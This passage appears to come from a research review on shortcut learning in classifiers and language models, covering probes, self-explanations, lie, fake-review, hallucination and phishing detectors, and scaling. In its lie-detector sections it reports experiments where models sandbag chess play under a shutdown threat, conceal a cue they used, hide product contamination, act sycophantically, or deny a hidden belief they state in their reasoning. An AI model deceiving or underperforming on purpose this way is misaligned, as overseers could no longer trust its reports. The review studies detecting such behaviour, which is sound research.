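A probe's accuracy also means little without the right baseline. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) used probes to predict which of five ingredients, such as garlic and butter, a model would leave out of a recipe. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time. Always predicting the more common outcome was right 65.0% of the time, but predicting the usual outcome for each ingredient, without looking at the activations, was right 77.4% of the time. The probe beat this stronger baseline by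 only 6.4 percentage points.

It is also hard to show what drives a decision with more elaborate tools. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising behaviours from ordinary use of language models and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the researchers' system renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in 1 of 30 responses.

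The researchers then asked another AI model to predict whether such edits would change a behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could use one of three tools that describe activations, while others had only the conversation. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but when the feature did cause the behaviour, one tool's output included that fact in only 0.6% of cases. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide a behaviour, so they may be better at revealing an unusual trait than at explaining an ordinary decision.

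### Can the model simply state its rule?

It would be much easier to ask a classifier what rule it uses. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) tried this with GPT-3 in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* They fine-tuned it to classify strings of five words by simple rules, such as whether the string contains "lizard". To check that GPT-3 had learned something close to the intended rule, they also tested it on strings altered in ways such as misspelling or reordering the words. It classified both ordinary and altered strings with over 90% accuracy for ten kinds of rule.

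When the researchers asked GPT-3 to state those rules in its own words, it got none of 200 right. After they trained it on correct explanations of other rules, it still scored 0% on seven of the ten kinds. In a separate test, they put labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, and used only the three kinds of rule that each model classified best. GPT-3 stated 7% of the rules correctly and GPT-4 stated 72%.

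GPT-4's score is encouraging, but a correct statement is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. A model can work out the rule from labelled examples in the prompt, as any reader could, without knowing how it classifies. This matters especially for artifacts because, under perfect confounding, the intended rule fits every training example and is often the more natural description. A model that classifies by the artifact might therefore still report the intended rule.

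Results from newer models are mixed. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) offers stronger evidence that a fine-tuned model can describe what it learned. The study fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between things like condos or loans according to randomly generated preference weights, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet. The models could report these weights accurately, and they could not have guessed them from common sense because the weights were random. Further training made their reports more accurate, even for decisions outside the fine-tuning.

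In Agarwal's recipe experiment, by contrast, training made a model's reports about its own behavior less accurate. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to avoid the five ingredients raised the share of dishes for which it avoided all of them from 4% to about 90%. But when asked which ingredients it would avoid, it named an average of 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before training. A version trained by reinforcement learning named 0.07. One likely reason is that the training suppressed the words themselves, since the reinforcement-learning version also mostly stopped naming the ingredients when asked what a professional chef would use.

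Training can make models' reports of their own behaviour much more accurate. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of models to have known behaviours, including 98 that followed a simple heuristic such as always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights that makes such models describe their own behaviour when asked. Qwen3 models of three sizes described their behaviour correctly less than 10% of the time without the adapter. On behaviours held out from its training, the adapter raised accuracy to 37.7% for the smallest model and 77.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters.

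These reports still include false alarms. In one test, an adapter reported sandbagging in 33.0% of responses from two models trained to sandbag, but also in 15.8% of responses from similar models without that training. A report is therefore a lead that the developer still needs to test.

We can test a model's explanation of its own answer by asking it for a small edit to the text that would change that answer, then giving it the edited text to see whether the answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models this way on text classification. Larger models succeeded much more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. When the models first had to identify the reasons for their answer, their edits overlapped more with the evidence that people had marked as relevant, but success did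 not consistently improve and was often lower. An explanation can therefore look more sensible while predicting the model's behaviour less well.

An edit that changes a model's prediction exposes a shortcut only if the right answer stays the same. Any good sentiment classifier should change its answer when an edit turns praise into criticism, so finding such an edit doesn't show whether the model relies on the rule or on an artifact.

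### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What a positive result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact gap with a control | The correlation in the training data makes the classifier worse on conflicting examples | Which feature is responsible, if several vary together |
| Edit that removes a feature | Changing the text in this way changes the prediction | Whether the edit changed anything else, and whether the feature is an artifact |
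| Probe | The activations contain information about the feature | Whether the classifier uses that information |
| Self-report | The model can produce a description to test | Whether the description matches its behaviour |

Probes and self-reports are most useful for suggesting what to test. Edits and accuracy gaps can then provide evidence of reliance. The control for an accuracy gap requires a second training run and data in which the artifact is decorrelated from the label. A developer with enough of that data could train the final classifier on it, so the control is mainly a research tool. Edits are more practical when that data is missing, and they can be cheap. Ravuru and Srivastava spent less than $10 finding the ten MultiNLI patterns and generating the edits.

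## What happens when the rule is as hard as spotting a lie or a fraud?

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that people detect deception with about 54% accuracy, barely better than chance. Classifiers trained to spot lies, fake reviews or made-up answers often score above 90% on their own test data, so something other than deception may have separated the two classes. Lying was also among the weakest features in the feature-strength study, which suggests that many artifacts could be stronger.

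### A detector for a model's own lies

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis that earlier lie detectors failed because they were trained on lies that the model itself had not told, and so learned the wrong features. The researchers got open-weight models (models anyone can download) to tell their own lies, then fine-tuned the same models to answer the question "did you lie?"

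A false statement is a lie only if it contradicts what the model believes. To check this, the researchers first asked each question neutrally and recorded the answer as the model's belief. They then asked again under pressure, such as a threat or a role to play, and treated an answer that contradicted the belief as a candidate lie. Next, they challenged the model ("Are you sure?") to see whether it would keep that answer. Finally, GPT-5 judged the candidates, given the correct answers, and changed about 25% of the labels.

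The result was about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one setting, the instructions told a chess-playing model that it would be shut down and deleted if its rating rose above 1,200, and the model then picked a bad move. In another, the model saw examples in which a star marked the right answer, then chose a wrong answer with a star and explained its choice without mentioning the star. In others, the model hid a product's contamination while playing a company spokesperson, or agreed with a user's mistaken opinion (sycophancy).

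The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3 models on half of the lie types. Each training set had about 5,000 examples, split equally between lies and truths. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those lie types, but levelled off at about 0.70 to 0.75 on the types left out of training, barely better than prompting the same models without fine-tuning. Neither longer training nor a wider mix of lies closed the gap. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples.

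Larger models often did better with no fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt. This comparison may overstate its advantage, because each model apparently judged its own lies and some lies are easier to spot than others. In the debate settings, for example, anyone who reads the whole transcript can see that the model was instructed to lie. Fine-tuning Qwen3-235B gave inconclusive results, partly because the model had little room to improve.

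Detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike. One trained on models denying an ability also worked in the chess setting, where models pretended to play badly, but one trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

The published examples suggest a cue the detectors could have used. In the chess pair, only the deceptive transcript contains the threat of shutdown, and in the multiple-choice pair, only the deceptive one contains a star. If the rest of the data follows this pattern, a detector could separate lies from truths by detecting the pressure, without evaluating the answer. That would not help with a new type of lie, where the pressure takes another form.

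### Three explanations for poor transfer

Hopkins and colleagues conclude that their detectors learned the surface form of each setting, which would be shortcut learning. Two other explanations also fit the results.

The label may have meant different things in different settings. A model playing a spokesperson may not be lying in the same sense as one that denies a fact it stated a moment earlier. A model that gives in to a user may be reacting to the wording, with no plan to mislead anyone. In one sycophancy setting, GPT-5's review changed 46% of the labels. GPT-5's agreement with a human annotator ranged from 60% to 100% across categories, with at most ten examples in each. If the rule changes between settings, even a detector that learned the training rule perfectly would fail in a new setting.

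The model may also be unable to detect the lie. If it chose an answer because of a star, it may not have access to that reason when it explains the answer. The researchers found that models judged transcripts better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than about themselves. This fits that explanation, although the models may also just be avoiding breaking character. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors on an earlier benchmark also transferred poorly, particularly when the transcript alone did not reveal the lie.

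These explanations make different predictions:

- If the detector learned an artifact, it should do badly, often worse than chance, when the artifact points the wrong way. The same model should improve after training on data without the artifact.
- If the rule changed, careful judges should disagree about the labels, or should apply different standards in different settings.
- If the model lacks the ability, its score should stay low even when the training and test data come from the same source and contain no artifact.

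The lie-detector study can't distinguish between these explanations, because it has no training set in which honest and dishonest answers have the same surface cues. High scores on familiar lies don't prove that a model can spot lying, since an artifact could produce the same scores. The pattern of transfer makes an artifact likely, but the unstable labels suggest that a changing rule also played a part.

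### Fake reviews from two sources

Research on fake reviews offers a cleaner test. The widely used OpSpam dataset has 1,600 hotel reviews. Paid writers invented the deceptive half, and the truthful half came from websites such as TripAdvisor and Yelp. The intended rule is whether a review is deceptive, but a rule based only on where the review came from would also label every review correctly.

Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, measured how much this kind of confounding matters. They asked phone owners to review phones they liked and disliked, either honestly or by claiming the opposite of what they thought. Other participants invented reviews of phones they had never owned. The researchers also collected Amazon reviews by verified buyers, matched as far as possible by phone and rating. They then trained a conventional classifier,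 using word counts and similar features, to tell different pairs of these groups apart.

| What differed between the fake and truthful reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only whether the review was truthful | 60–70% |
| Truthfulness and whether the writer owned the phone | 66–74% |
| Truthfulness and the source of the review | 84–87% |
| All three | 88% |

The classifier separated fake paid reviews from truthful Amazon reviews almost exactly as accurately as it separated truthful paid reviews from truthful Amazon reviews. A real difference in truthfulness therefore added little when the reviews also came from different sources. Paid participants wrote "smartphone" more often than Amazon customers did, so when all the fake reviews were paid and all the truthful ones came from Amazon, "smartphone" became one of the strongest signs of a fake review. Some of the Amazon reviews may also have been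 fake, which would make truthfulness look less useful than it is.

Miah and colleagues fine-tuned newer language models on OpSpam and, separately, on the reviews Soldner and colleagues collected from phone owners, where the fake and truthful reviews came from the same source. They also prompted the models without any examples.

| Model | Method | Accuracy on OpSpam | Accuracy on same-source reviews |
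|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted | 52% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned | 92% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompted | 49% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fine-tuned | 90% | 74% |

With prompting alone, OpSpam was the harder dataset for both models, but after fine-tuning it was the easier one by 17 to 19 points. So the models learned from OpSpam's labels to use something they hadn't recognized as a sign of deception, most likely the source of the reviews. The two datasets also differ in subject and in the kind of lie, because OpSpam's writers invented a hotel stay while the phone owners misreported a real opinion. The models were trained on each dataset separately, so these scores don't show how well an OpSpam classifier would do on the phone reviews.

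Even so, the same-source results give some evidence about the models' ability, because that artifact no longer predicts the label when the source is held fixed. Models with 8 or 9 billion parameters still got about a quarter of these reviews wrong. Short reviews may contain little evidence of whether the writer is lying. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reaches a similar view using a dataset that labels a text as deceptive when it contradicts what its writer believes, whether or not it is factually correct. Models that did well on older deception datasets consistently failed on this one.

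### Made-up answers

Hallucination detectors are meant to identify when a language model has stated something false or unsupported as fact. Many use the model's activations, because these may represent the model's uncertainty.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that the type of task is a strong artifact in RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers that models wrote from supplied documents. The benchmark mixes three tasks, and Llama-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers when turning structured data into prose, 52% when answering questions and 46% when summarising. The researchers built a classifier that marks every data-to-prose answer as a hallucination and every other answer as sound. Its AUROC was 0.71, close to the 0.73 and 0.75 scored by two versions of the leading detector, ReDeEP.

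One version of ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.40 on data-to-prose, 0.64 on questions and 0.58 on summaries when it was tested on each task separately, so that the label could not be predicted from the task. Simple linear classifiers trained on the model's activations did somewhat better, at 0.64 to 0.69. Most of the headline score therefore came from the task, and only a weak signal remained without it. Every method scored close to chance when it was tuned or trained on RAGTruth and tested on another question-answering dataset.

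*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. Four of the datasets put both the correct and the made-up answer in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a measure of word similarity between answers had an AUROC of 0.98 without using any activations. The researchers' own probe scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

They also report that two probes reached 0.91 on HaluBench, a dataset they consider much cleaner. This is weaker evidence of real detection than it seems, because the word-similarity measure scored 0.77 there, well above chance.

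Some detectors try to predict an error before the model answers. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) point out that the question alone can reveal much about whether the answer will be wrong. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a detector can predict errors from the subject without learning whether the model knows a particular fact. Yes-or-no questions are also easier to get right by luck. To estimate how much a detector uses the model's knowledge of its own limits, the researchers estimate how well it could do from the question alone and subtract that from its score.

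A spurious correlation can also make a detector fail without appearing in the detector's labels. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on profiles of invented people and varied how often a surname determined facts such as birthplace. When surnames did not predict these facts, some detectors could identify when a model made up facts about people absent from its training data. As the correlation grew stronger, the models guessed from the surname with high confidence, and detection got much worse.

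Here the answering model learned the shortcut, and the detector lost the uncertainty it needed. A developer who saw only the detector's falling score might wrongly conclude that its training labels contained an artifact, but cleaning those labels would not restore the missing signal.

### Phishing emails

Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned three models to separate unwanted or fraudulent emails from legitimate ones. They used about 33,700 emails from the Enron collection, which date from the early 2000s, about 6,600 more varied ones from SpamAssassin, and about 18,600 from a newer phishing collection. One version of each model trained only on Enron, and another trained on all three collections. The F-scores were:

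| Model | Trained and tested on Enron | Trained and tested on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Mistral (12B) | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Every score in the table comes from the same kind of data the model trained on, so the scores don't establish the researchers' conclusion that some models generalise much better than others. Measuring transfer would require an Enron-trained model's scores on the other two collections, which the main results don't include. Gemma's low score on Enron also looks more like a poor training run than a lack of ability, since Gemma scored 0.91 on the combined data, more than half of which came from Enron.

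To diagnose the errors, the researchers used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word pushed a prediction up or down. They found that the Gemma model trained on all three collections treated a formal, professional style as a sign of legitimate mail. In a security newsletter labelled as spam, for example, "Security" and "Industry News" outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". This artifact is plausible, but the evidence is a handful of hand-picked examples. If it holds generally, it is dangerous, because a careful fraudster also writes professionally.

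The newsletter also shows that the rule is unclear. Spam is unwanted mail and phishing is fraud, so an honest newsletter can be spam without being phishing. Some labels were plainly wrong. One email marked as legitimate began with a request, familiar from scams, for confidence in a "transaction".

The researchers used Gemma to look for more such errors, and its confident predictions contradicted 17% of the labels in Enron and 22% in the phishing collection. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the same model's 91% accuracy on the combined test, and no person checked most of the flagged emails. The study gives reasons to suspect an artifact, a shifting rule and bad labels, but it can't be used to determine how much each contributed.

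### Lie detectors with the cues reversed

The best evidence that lie detectors learn artifacts comes from tests in which the truth and the suspected artifact point in opposite directions. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three such tests. In ordinary training data, an honest answer is usually also the more likely one, agrees with the beliefs of whatever character the model is playing, and follows instructions. The researchers separated each of these from the truth:

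- **Likelihood:** The prompt contains questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so another wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one.
- **The character's belief:** The model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
- **Following instructions:** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

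The researchers tested eight linear probes from earlier work. Each of them failed at least one test.

The researchers also tested the probes on 8,916 answers from three models, which answered either as an ordinary assistant or as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many probes failed to flag the characters' false claims. They did especially badly when the true and false answers followed the same character description, so that the description no longer indicated which answers were false.

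This study also provides evidence on the other two explanations. It counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. That definition stays the same across tests, though a reader may not want to call a flat-earther's answer a lie. The researchers also trained a new probe on simple facts, including cases where the right answer broke an instruction, and it passed all three tests. The activations must therefore have contained usable information about the truth, so inability can't explain the older probes' failures on these tests. However, the models knew these facts well, and harder lies might still leave no usable trace.

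Good transfer can also mislead. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly detected lies about science and history. But all the lies began with the same invitation to play a fiction game, and all the honest answers came from short, direct questions. These templates stayed the same when the subject changed, so the probe may have learned only to tell them apart.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined whether the models in such tests are lying at all. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might come to believe it or repeat it as a reflex. They studied seven families of models that others had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Poor results on these models may therefore be weak evidence that a lie detector doesn't work.

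They then trained 13 models that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One believed that the user was a woman and used feminine endings when translating the user's sentence into French, but then denied knowing the user's gender. Three detectors that didn't read the reasoning scored between 0.81 and 0.85 in balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and on truths) when the original models lied on request, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the 13 new models. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the new models, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

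Because the models' beliefs were checked, it is much less likely that this drop occurred because the models weren't really lying. The detectors may still have learned cues specific to lying on request, or the signal in the activations and answers they used may have been too weak for them to detect. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to train a detector on verified lies with the surface cues balanced, then test it on a different kind of verified lie.

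## Are stronger models and classifiers more prone to shortcuts?

A better model can apply harder rules, so one might expect shortcuts to fade as models improve. Some researchers have found that they do, while others have found that stronger models use shortcuts more. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "stronger", which can mean several things:

- a larger model, or one with better pretraining
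- more trainable parameters relative to the number of training examples
- a higher score on an in-distribution test
- more adaptation capacity, so that fine-tuning can change the model in more ways

A classifier can be built on a strong pretrained model and still have few parameters of its own, as with a linear probe on a huge model's activations.

### Higher scores

For test scores, arithmetic shows when the claim is true. Suppose a developer is choosing between two classifiers. One follows the intended rule imperfectly and gets 85% of texts right, whether or not the artifact agrees with the rule. The other relies on the artifact and gets 95% right when the artifact agrees with the rule, but only 40% when it conflicts.

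| Share of test examples that are aligned | Score of the rule-follower | Score of the artifact-user | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 92.3% | Artifact-user |
| 82% | 85% | 85% | Tie |
| 50% | 85% | 67.5% | Rule-follower |

In the first row, the artifact-user's score is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 40% = 92.3%. A developer who keeps the higher scorer will keep the artifact-user whenever more than about 82% of the test examples are aligned. Trying many versions and keeping the highest scorer makes it more likely that the developer keeps an artifact-user, if the versions differ in how much they use the artifact.

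This selection effect doesn't make every high score a sign of a shortcut. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT that had nearly identical in-distribution scores but generalized very differently, so choosing among them by score would have been close to choosing at random.

A developer who knows the artifact can easily avoid the problem by measuring accuracy separately on the conflicting examples. A test set of 1,000 texts in which 95% are aligned has 50 of them. An accuracy of 40% on those 50 has a standard error of about 7 points, which is small compared with the 45-point difference between the two classifiers.

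Good calibration doesn't rule out shortcuts either. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. A classifier that uses only an artifact that matches 90% of the labels, and always reports 90% confidence, is perfectly calibrated on in-distribution data. But it is wrong on every example where the artifact conflicts with the label, and it still reports 90% confidence on them.

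Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, made the stronger claim that better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts. They fine-tuned five older language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight classification tasks. They counted a prediction as "shortcut-cued" if the words that contributed most to it were also among the words most closely associated with that label in the data. By this standard, using "awesome" to recognise a positive review is a shortcut. They didn't test the models on examples where such words conflict with the correct label.

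Their results also vary too much between tasks to support a general rule. BERT had the highest share of shortcut-cued predictions both when judging whether a sentence is grammatical (67%) and when sorting questions by type (97%), but its calibration was the best on the first task and by far the worst on the second.

Their conclusion relies on a ratio, the F-score divided by the share of shortcut-cued predictions, which also falls when a model performs badly. On irony detection, RoBERTa had the lowest ratio and the best calibration, but its figures imply an F-score of only about 0.34, so it had probably learned very little about irony. A model that is often wrong can still be well calibrated if it is rarely confident.

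### More parameters than examples

The best-known evidence that larger models are more prone to shortcuts comes from image classification. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Gender was the artifact because it correlated with hair colour in the training photographs, and blond men were the smallest group. The researchers weighted the loss so that each combination of hair colour and gender counted equally in training, however few photographs it had.

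The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the test photographs in its worst group. Wider networks made fewer errors on average, but their worst-group error rose to more than 60%, even though the widest made no errors on the training photographs.

The researchers explain this by memorisation. A small network can't memorise its training data, so it can reduce its heavily weighted errors on blond men only by learning to recognise blond hair. A large network can instead use gender for most photographs and memorise the exceptions. Training seems to favour whichever solution requires less memorising. When aligned examples far outnumber conflicting ones and the artifact is easier to read than the rule, using the artifact and memorising a few exceptions requires less. The linear model of Puli and colleagues, which used random noise to memorise its conflicting examples, is a simple example.

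This result is narrower than the claim people often take from it, because larger size only undid the benefit of giving small groups extra weight. Without that weight, networks of every size did badly on the worst group, so small networks were no safer. In a simulation with 3,000 data points, Sagawa and colleagues also found that larger size stopped being harmful when aligned and conflicting examples were equally common. The large models then had lower worst-group error than any of the small ones.

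Stronger models may also be more prone to shortcuts when the intended rule is noisy. In the main version of that simulation, the rule's features were so noisy that the best possible classifier could get only about 84% of the labels right from them. Sreekumar and Boddeti found that larger networks relied less on the artifact in WINDMILL, where the rule predicted every label. But larger networks relied on the artifact more in another of their synthetic datasets, where the two classes overlapped and no boundary could label every point correctly, especially if few training points broke the correlation.

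Extra capacity may help as long as the network can use it to learn the rule. Once the rule can explain no more of the labels, the network may use the remaining capacity to memorise, which would make the artifact an easier basis for its other predictions. Labels for hard rules are often noisy, as in Hopkins and colleagues' study of models' own lies. Extra capacity could therefore do harm in the tasks where developers most want a strong classifier, although nobody has shown this for language models.

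Comparing small and large networks in this sense is little help in choosing a language model to fine-tune, because nearly all language models count as large. Even the smaller version of BERT has about 110 million parameters, and Niven and Kao trained BERT on 1,210 items. A developer who moves from a model with 8 billion parameters to one with 70 billion doesn't gain the ability to memorise the training set, since the smaller model could already do that.

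The result may be more relevant to linear probes. A probe on 4,096 activations can usually fit any labelling of 1,000 texts unless the developer penalises large weights, but it cannot do so for 100,000 texts.

### Larger pretrained models

By the earlier calculation, an ideal learner follows the rule once it can apply the rule more accurately than the artifact predicts the labels. Larger pretrained models should therefore do better, unless the confounding is perfect.

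Early results on word overlap fit this prediction. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, fine-tuned the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI, then tested them on the word-overlap part of HANS. Each figure is the median of six runs.

| Model | Passes through the training data | Ordinary test | Aligned examples | Conflicting examples | Artifact gap |
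|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 93.7 |
| BERT large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 63.5 |
| BERT base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 18.5 |
| BERT large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 4.2 |

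The large version always had the smaller gap, and longer training also narrowed it. Ordinary test scores hardly changed, so they barely reflected these differences.

The gap alone can be misleading. After six passes, BERT base had a gap of 18.5 points, nearly as small as BERT large's, but much of the narrowing came from a drop in its accuracy on aligned examples, from 97.3% to 62.0%. It still got fewer than half of the conflicting examples right.

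These models and the hair-colour networks both had a few conflicting examples in their training data. The large image networks apparently memorised theirs, while the large language models seem to have learned something general, even though such examples made up less than 0.1% of MultiNLI. Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger pretrained models are better at learning from rare cases. As indirect evidence, they compared the original models' perplexity on new sentences (lower perplexity means better predictions). The large versions' perplexity was only 4–8% lower than the base versions' on common kinds of sentence, but 15–33% lower on unusual ones. This agrees with Warstadt and colleagues' results on the amount of pretraining data.

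Size didn't help on every task. When the models had to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, the larger version sometimes had the larger gap (70.9 points for the larger RoBERTa and 68.2 for the smaller, after six passes). The conflicting pairs included "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" No model got more than 42% of the conflicting pairs right.

Two years later, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, compared BERT with three Llama models. They planted artifacts in reviews and short online comments. In one case, the word "honestly" appeared more often in reviews with higher ratings. In another, they rewrote texts in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway, and the style went with the label. After fine-tuning, they tested each model once with the correlation intact and once with it reversed. Across their 12 combinations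 of dataset and artifact, macro-F1 fell by these amounts on average when the correlation was reversed:

| Model | Average fall in macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| BERT | 0.33 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.11 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.16 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.15 |

All three Llama models did much better than BERT, but the larger Llama 2 did no better than the smaller one. Most of the difference between the two Llama 2 models comes from the reviews with "honestly", where Llama2-13B fell by 0.56 and Llama2-7B by 0.04. Without that case, their average falls are 0.13 and 0.12. Llama3-8B, which had better pretraining, fell more than Llama2-7B for some of the subtler artifacts, such as an author's style. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may also be better at detecting subtle artifacts.

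Part of Llama2-7B's advantage over BERT may also be misleading, because a model that learns less from its training data will also learn less about the artifact in it. On restaurant and business reviews where mentions of countries or cities correlated with the rating, Llama2-7B scored 0.46 with the correlation intact, while BERT scored 0.65. When the correlation was reversed, Llama2-7B still scored higher, 0.42 against 0.32.

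### The same data at different sizes

More recent studies give cleaner comparisons because they fine-tuned models from one family on the same data. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2 models on simple facts in which each type of fact had its own grammatical pattern. For example, facts about which country something belongs to came in sentences such as "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". They then tested the models on the same facts in a pattern that had always gone with another type of fact, such as the genre of a film or book.

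| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy with the usual pattern | Accuracy with another type's pattern | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Model size made no consistent difference. The ideal-learner calculation predicts this, because the type of fact and the sentence pattern always appeared together in training, so the larger models had no more evidence against the artifact than the smaller ones.

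Size did help when the researchers reworded the usual pattern, with accuracy rising from 0.53 in the smallest model to 0.84 in the largest. But when they applied the reworded pattern of one type to facts of another type, the largest model's accuracy fell to 0.50. Testing only ordinary rewordings would have made the largest model seem much more robust than it was.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined a much wider range of sizes, using the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Tülu 3, a family of chat models with public fine-tuning data. All three versions learned from the same examples, which contained accidental correlations between prompts and responses. For example, answers in Malay and Indonesian tended to be short. The researchers added such features to new prompts, in this case by translating English questions into Malay, and measured how much the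 responses changed.

Models of all three sizes had learned the three correlations that the researchers compared, so a fiftyfold increase in size did not remove the problem. The smallest model followed the correlations most consistently, but there was no clear trend beyond that. These models write answers instead of assigning labels, but using the language of a question to decide whether to answer briefly is similar to assigning a label.

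Murray and colleagues also searched for misplaced behaviours in commercial models from late 2025. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer, so it evidently could do the sum. For each model and type of behaviour, an automated search produced 75 promising cases, and an AI judge decided how many were real failures. For unwarranted contradiction, the share fell from 52% for Haiku 4.5 to 39% for Sonnet 4.5 and 9% for Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. For unnecessary code, the shares were 28%, 15% and 32%, in the same order. These figures measure how often the search succeeded, not how often users would see a failure. The models' developers also don't publish their training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of capability.

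The study of feature strength tested how the ranking of features changes as models grow, again under perfect confounding. For linear probes, the ranking hardly changed. The strengths in Qwen3-1.7B had rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with those in four other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning strengths were less stable, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.92, the lowest for the largest model.

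In Qwen3.6-27B, the safety-relevant features all became stronger under fine-tuning. The harmfulness feature strengthened a lot, and the others, including lying, strengthened less. A larger model trained to detect harmful text may therefore learn the intended rule rather than a weaker artifact in more cases. The lying feature remained too weak for developers to count on the same result in a lie detector.

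### Learning more from prompts and rewards

A model can also be stronger in that it learns faster from examples. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) studied models that learn a task from four labelled examples in the prompt, without updating their weights. They added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the prompt's examples of one label. They then added the same trigger to test texts with a different label and measured how far accuracy fell.

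They concluded that larger models are more likely to use such shortcuts. Averages over their four datasets give only partial support:

| Model | Accuracy without the trigger | Fall with the trigger word | Fall with the trigger sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
| OPT-2.7B | 82.7% | 5.4 points | 30.9 points |
| OPT-6.7B | 86.8% | 9.4 points | 29.5 points |
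| OPT-13B | 90.0% | 18.9 points | 32.9 points |

The trigger sentence lowers accuracy by nearly the same amount at every model size, while only the largest model's drop stands out with the trigger word. The largest model also started from a higher accuracy, so it had more accuracy to lose. It still classified 57% of the texts with the trigger sentence correctly, compared with 52% to 57% for the smaller models.

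Tang and colleagues also compared two versions of GPT-2. The trigger word lowered accuracy by an average of 34 points in the large version but only 1 point in the small one. However, the small version scored about 50% on these two-label tasks even without a trigger, no better than guessing. It apparently couldn't learn anything from the examples in the prompt, including a shortcut.

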